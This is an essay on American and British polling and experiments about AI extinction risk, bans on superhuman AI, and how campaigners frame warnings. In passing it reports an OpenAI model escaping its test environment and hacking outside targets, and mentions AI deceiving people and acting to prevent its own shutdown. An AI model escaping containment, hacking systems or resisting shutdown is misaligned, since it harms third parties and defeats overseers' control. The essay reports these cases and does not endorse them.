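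AIPI found the same pattern for data centres, using identical wording for the ban each time. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules for its AI systems, 57% wanted the ban. When the data centre came with safety and security rules and retraining for workers, 38% wanted the ban and 47% accepted the data centre.

Questions that let people support several policies at once can also inflate the figure for each. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with an immediate pause, but the shares supporting each add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have meant that they would accept either. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes probably contributed too. Among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, heavy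 regulation and an immediate pause were the most popular approaches, but 39% also supported unrestricted development.

### Banning superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette also described "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, and asked how companies should develop it. Three in ten said it should never be developed. About a third said it should be developed only after someone has confirmed it is safe and controllable. Another 16% supported developing it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

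This is better evidence of support for a permanent ban than AIPI's 21%, because people could choose "never" from a range of positions that included waiting for proof of safety. Before answering, they read a description that covered large benefits and extreme risks. It also included the claim that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

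Agreement is much higher when a question only sets a condition. In AIPI's June poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems. They may have seen no conflict, because the ban would have stopped anything more powerful than current AI, while the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, which some voters may have thought was far off. The word "ban" may also have put off some voters who like the idea of waiting for proof.

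### Falling behind China

The most common political argument against slowing down AI development is that China would take the lead, and Trump has given this as his reason for opposing a slowdown. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, about eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

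Other polls suggest that many Americans don't see AI as a race their country must win. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, while 34% thought it somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. More people believed that China was ahead (36%) than that the US was (12%), so those who gave US leadership less importance don't seem to have done so because they thought America had already won. Fortune reported that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did.

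None of these polls asked people to accept a specific loss to China in return for a pause. Fox's poll came closest, but "careful" is an easy answer to choose, and a voter may think that a careful country can still win. A better test would ask one random group whether the US should pause even if China carries on, and another whether it should pause if China does too. Much higher support in the second group would mean that support for a pause depends heavily on Chinese cooperation.

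### How much AI matters to voters

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed Americans the CAIS statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. The main reasons people gave for disagreeing were that other problems were more important and that AI would not cause human extinction. But agreeing is easy, because it doesn't require giving up another priority or supporting a particular law.

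Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The poll for The Argument measured it by asking 3,008 registered voters, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Jain reported that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

So about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the whole difference. In this poll, people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

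Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. They could choose only two issues, and an issue that ranks third can still matter a great deal. Some may doubt that any politician could prevent the disaster. Others may have called extinction "likely" only because people tend to agree with survey statements. If so, the 25% includes many people who don't really expect to die because of AI, so their priorities make sense.

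Another explanation, from Jain, is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that have had the most exposure to AI. He compared this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the US. Overturning it was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

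Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that about 70% of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the effects of AI.

By autumn 2026, AI had become an issue in the campaign for the 3 November midterm elections, and data centres were prominent in several major races. In AIPI's June poll, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. But according to 商傳媒, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be.

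Other polls from 2026 didn't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues, though their results can make it look like a leading one. The 77% who told Fox News that regulation was urgent were judging AI on its own. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that 84% of registered voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). But voters could call all four a threat, and a voter who did so might still choose a candidate on immigration alone.

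### Extinction compared with other AI worries

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, while 84% saw a threat to workers. Everyday harms also ranked well above extinction in YouGov's spring list of worries.

Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33% chose autonomous agents. This suggests that an extinction warning about AI escaping human control describes the less common fear. It doesn't show that Americans rank extinction below lesser harms, because human misuse of AI could also kill everyone.

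Bryson Gillette asked adults whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. For extinction, 66% said it was, the same share as for AI becoming impossible to control, and the shares for the other four risks were between 61% and 65%. Respondents may not have distinguished much between the items, since one would expect extinction to stand out from a list that also included changes to society's values. Another 23% said that possible extinction was a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought it too unlikely to count, while others may have been confused by the phrase "reason not to develop".

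Extinction stood out slightly more among people who knew more about AI. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, a larger share than for any other risk. Of the lowest scorers, 48% did. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who have followed the debate about AI risk are more likely to know both facts, so high scores may partly reflect earlier exposure to extinction warnings.

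## Do extinction warnings change minds, and how does each camp read the polls?

Bryson Gillette's quiz can't show whether learning about AI made people fear extinction or whether people who already feared it had learned more. Experiments that give an extinction warning to randomly chosen people can distinguish between these explanations.

### What experiments have found

The main evidence comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone outside a control group read five headlines with short introductions, either all about existential threats from AI,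 all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

The existential headlines had a small effect. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than people who read nothing. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25. Either result is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. With that many hypotheses, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none were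 true.

They mainly asked whether extinction warnings distract people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and they found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the side that takes extinction seriously, welcomes the finding. It notes that Hoes dismissed extinction fears as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding, so she was unlikely to be biased in favour of those fears.

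But survey respondents can say they worry about every risk at once, while legislators, editors and funders have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Participants also answered right after reading the headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up. In some of the experiments, they invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report in the article's main text whether the headlines made anyone more likely to sign.

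A smaller experiment, run for a master's dissertation at Oxford, did report on policy views. As Johanna describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

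The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. Both the hopeful and the frightening article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. Johanna urges caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the writing could also explain the differences.

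Few randomised experiments compare extinction warnings with messages about jobs, children or fraud, and few experiments measure what people do afterwards. Most other tests ask the same people for their views before and after they see a message. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and stories about one victim raised it more than statistics did. The most compelling was an invented story about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. This suggests that a large future danger can hold people's attention if a writer describes its effect on one victim.

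### The case for saying it plainly

Advocates of plain extinction warnings argue that the public already accepts the danger, so softening the message gains nothing. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, cites the 59% of Americans who agreed with the CAIS statement in its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. It also cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and a YouGov poll in which 74% of Britons wanted their government to prevent anyone from quickly creating superhuman AI.

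Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fullest argument for speaking openly. His *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if people who fear extinction act as though the fear is shameful, others will treat it that way. According to a summary in the discussion under the post, people who are worried about superintelligence often talk about a milder danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus, because they expect it to be better received. Often it isn't, and they lose the chance to make their real argument, confuse anyone trying to follow it, and may start a quarrel with someone who shares their main fear. The summary adds that a poor response to an embarrassed speaker is weak evidence of how people would respond to a confident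 one.

Soares has some evidence that a direct approach can work. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares made his case and Greg Kestin, a physicist, presented counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

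Respondents chose from seven bands and the median moved up by one, so the jump is smaller than it looks. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. The clearest movement was among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine gave a higher estimate and none gave a lower one. The study had no comparison group, one of its two investigators was the speaker, and only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys. These respondents had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement when they arrived.

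*AI x-risk in the news* reports that people's concern rose by an average of more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after they read an article from The Economist. AIGSI × AISGF, an advocacy group whose chatbot argues that AI might kill everyone, says the chatbot's users moved on average nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind". People who choose to argue with such a chatbot are probably more open to persuasion than most.

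The obvious reply is that agreeing with a poll statement commits people to nothing. Jain found that nearly all the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues, which is the hardest result for this camp to explain. Agreement also isn't universal. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% endorsed the CAIS statement.

Soares's side could answer that voters seldom hear politicians talk about extinction without hedging, so they have had little reason to treat it as a political issue. That may be true, but the CAIS statement was a very direct warning, and YouGov found that concern had not risen six months later.

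The camp also disagrees with other supporters of regulation about what a warning is for. In the discussion under Soares's post, one defender of his argument recalled advising the backers of California's SB 1047 to present it explicitly as a response to the threat of extinction, expecting this to make the bill less likely to pass but improve the wider debate. Another participant thought people in Washington had become more open to such arguments almost entirely because AI had become more capable. On that view, the wording of warnings matters much less than either camp believes.

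### The case for starting with jobs and children

Other campaigners think agreement about extinction is too shallow to build a movement on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid AI takeover sounds unrealistic. And people engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, which nobody can do with a machine takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move the public on nuclear war because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

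They therefore recommend starting with jobs and with children's relationships with chatbots, then steering the resulting anger towards safety testing, independent audits and legal liability. Those measures would also help against catastrophic risks. They accept that this could fail if politicians stop at something like age limits for chatbots. They also say they have no direct experimental evidence that the three psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

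Their main evidence is a message test, which they call "experimental validation". In October 2025, 1,063 Americans on opt-in panels answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times. From each group of four, respondents picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. The set had three messages on each of six themes. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

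This study goes further than a poll that ranks worries because people judged actual messages, but they judged which ones they thought would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues describe no control group, no measurement of opinions before and after, and no count of petitions signed. The method also ranks some theme last even if every message would have worked or none would. The study is decent evidence that people find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction when they see both, but much weaker evidence that an extinction warning fails when people see it alone.

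The details of the test raise further doubts. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average score for the mental health theme. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Three poorly chosen messages about extinction could have had a similar effect on that theme's score. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people recoil from reminders of death. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

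Another reason jobs may be a difficult theme is that even a concrete harm doesn't automatically persuade people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen groups that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the nearest date did little to make people worry about losing their own job. One of the researchers, Anil Menon, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The experiment is more than two years old, and layoffs since then may have made the threat feel closer.

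Some campaigners want a broader movement because they think warnings about extinction draw too few people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that conversations about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement covering so many issues could end up with laws on data centres and child safety but none on extinction.

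Bryson Gillette's survey fits this reading worst, because respondents accepted extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI at least as often as any other risk. Polls about general concern also give the reading little support. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%, while their own survey found 57% concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. People appear to worry about all of these in similar numbers, so the case for concrete harms depends on what motivates them.

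Concrete evidence may persuade people more than a change of subject does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and many participants treated catastrophe as conjecture. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the larger dangers began to seem plausible. Engagious recommends starting with jobs and children, then describing this incident, and only then raising catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

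The groups were small and made up of different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain the whole shift. Participants in July supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners who mainly want those rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

### Two objections that pull apart

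Some critics say that campaigners have manufactured the alarm. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The polls give this view some support. Advocacy groups paid for some of the polls with the highest figures, and few Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction when the pollster didn't suggest it. Organised persuasion does exist. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Bay Area gathering on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

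Opponents of regulation organise too. The pro-AI campaign network Leading the Future claims to have raised $140m, according to Transformer. The hardest finding for Andreessen's side to explain is the rise from 7% to 24% in the share of Americans who named AI without a prompt, since no leading question suggested it to them. Campaigns may have helped to cause that rise, but a fear spread by paid campaigns is still real.

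Other critics agree that the fear is real and blame the warnings for it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that respected people telling end-of-the-world stories had done a lot of damage and were scaring off investment that would make AI safer. *Nature*'s editors objected for a different reason in a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and wanted attention on the harms AI already causes.

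A critic can't fully hold both objections. If the fear is merely a product of polling, warnings can't have done much harm by spreading it. The critic could consistently say that warnings have caused some fear and polls exaggerate it, but would then need evidence that concern rose as the warnings multiplied. YouGov's series counts most against that claim, because about as many Americans were concerned in spring 2026 as in April 2023.

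The cause of public distrust of AI is unclear. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science or science in general, and worried most about unintended consequences. Their views didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them started using AI. The study doesn't establish whether media coverage caused the distrust, and AI use might have grown faster without the warnings. Johanna's experiment hints more directly that warnings can do harm, because readers found the most frightening article less credible. That would damage trust in the person giving the warning before it damaged trust in AI.

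A warning that calms or motivates almost everyone could still push one reader towards violence, and a survey average would not show it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people, and that organised politics gives anger a safer outlet.

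### Could warnings make AI a partisan issue?

Liberals have become more worried about extinction since 2023 while conservatives have not, and one reason may be who is giving the warnings. Engagious found that the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. All three gave warnings again in September 2026, which could have widened the gap, although no poll isolates that effect.

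Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cautions that comparing AI to other major threats, as that statement did, might provoke a backlash from people who care more about those threats or people who find the comparison absurd. Rethink adds that its data don't clearly show this happening.

The parties are much closer on policy. In June the AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 87% and 82% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control. Republicans were more likely to support export controls (72% to 61%) and testing AI for threats to national security (65% to 56%). But it is easy for both parties to agree that dangerous machines should have an off switch. Support for SB 1047 fell when voters learned who was on each side, and they will learn the same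 about any real bill.

Other research suggests that AI had not yet divided people politically the way climate change has. The study of public views of AI science found them less politicised than views of climate science. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy about AI and the economy, starting from the observation that AI had not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. Both studies predate the warnings of September 2026 and the midterm campaign that autumn.

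Dropping extinction from the message might not keep the issue out of party politics. McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, describes the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaires, and Bernie Sanders was the first prominent politician to take up the cause. That language may bring in young people and trade unionists while putting off Republicans who like the idea of an off switch. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules, and they worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some of the conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.
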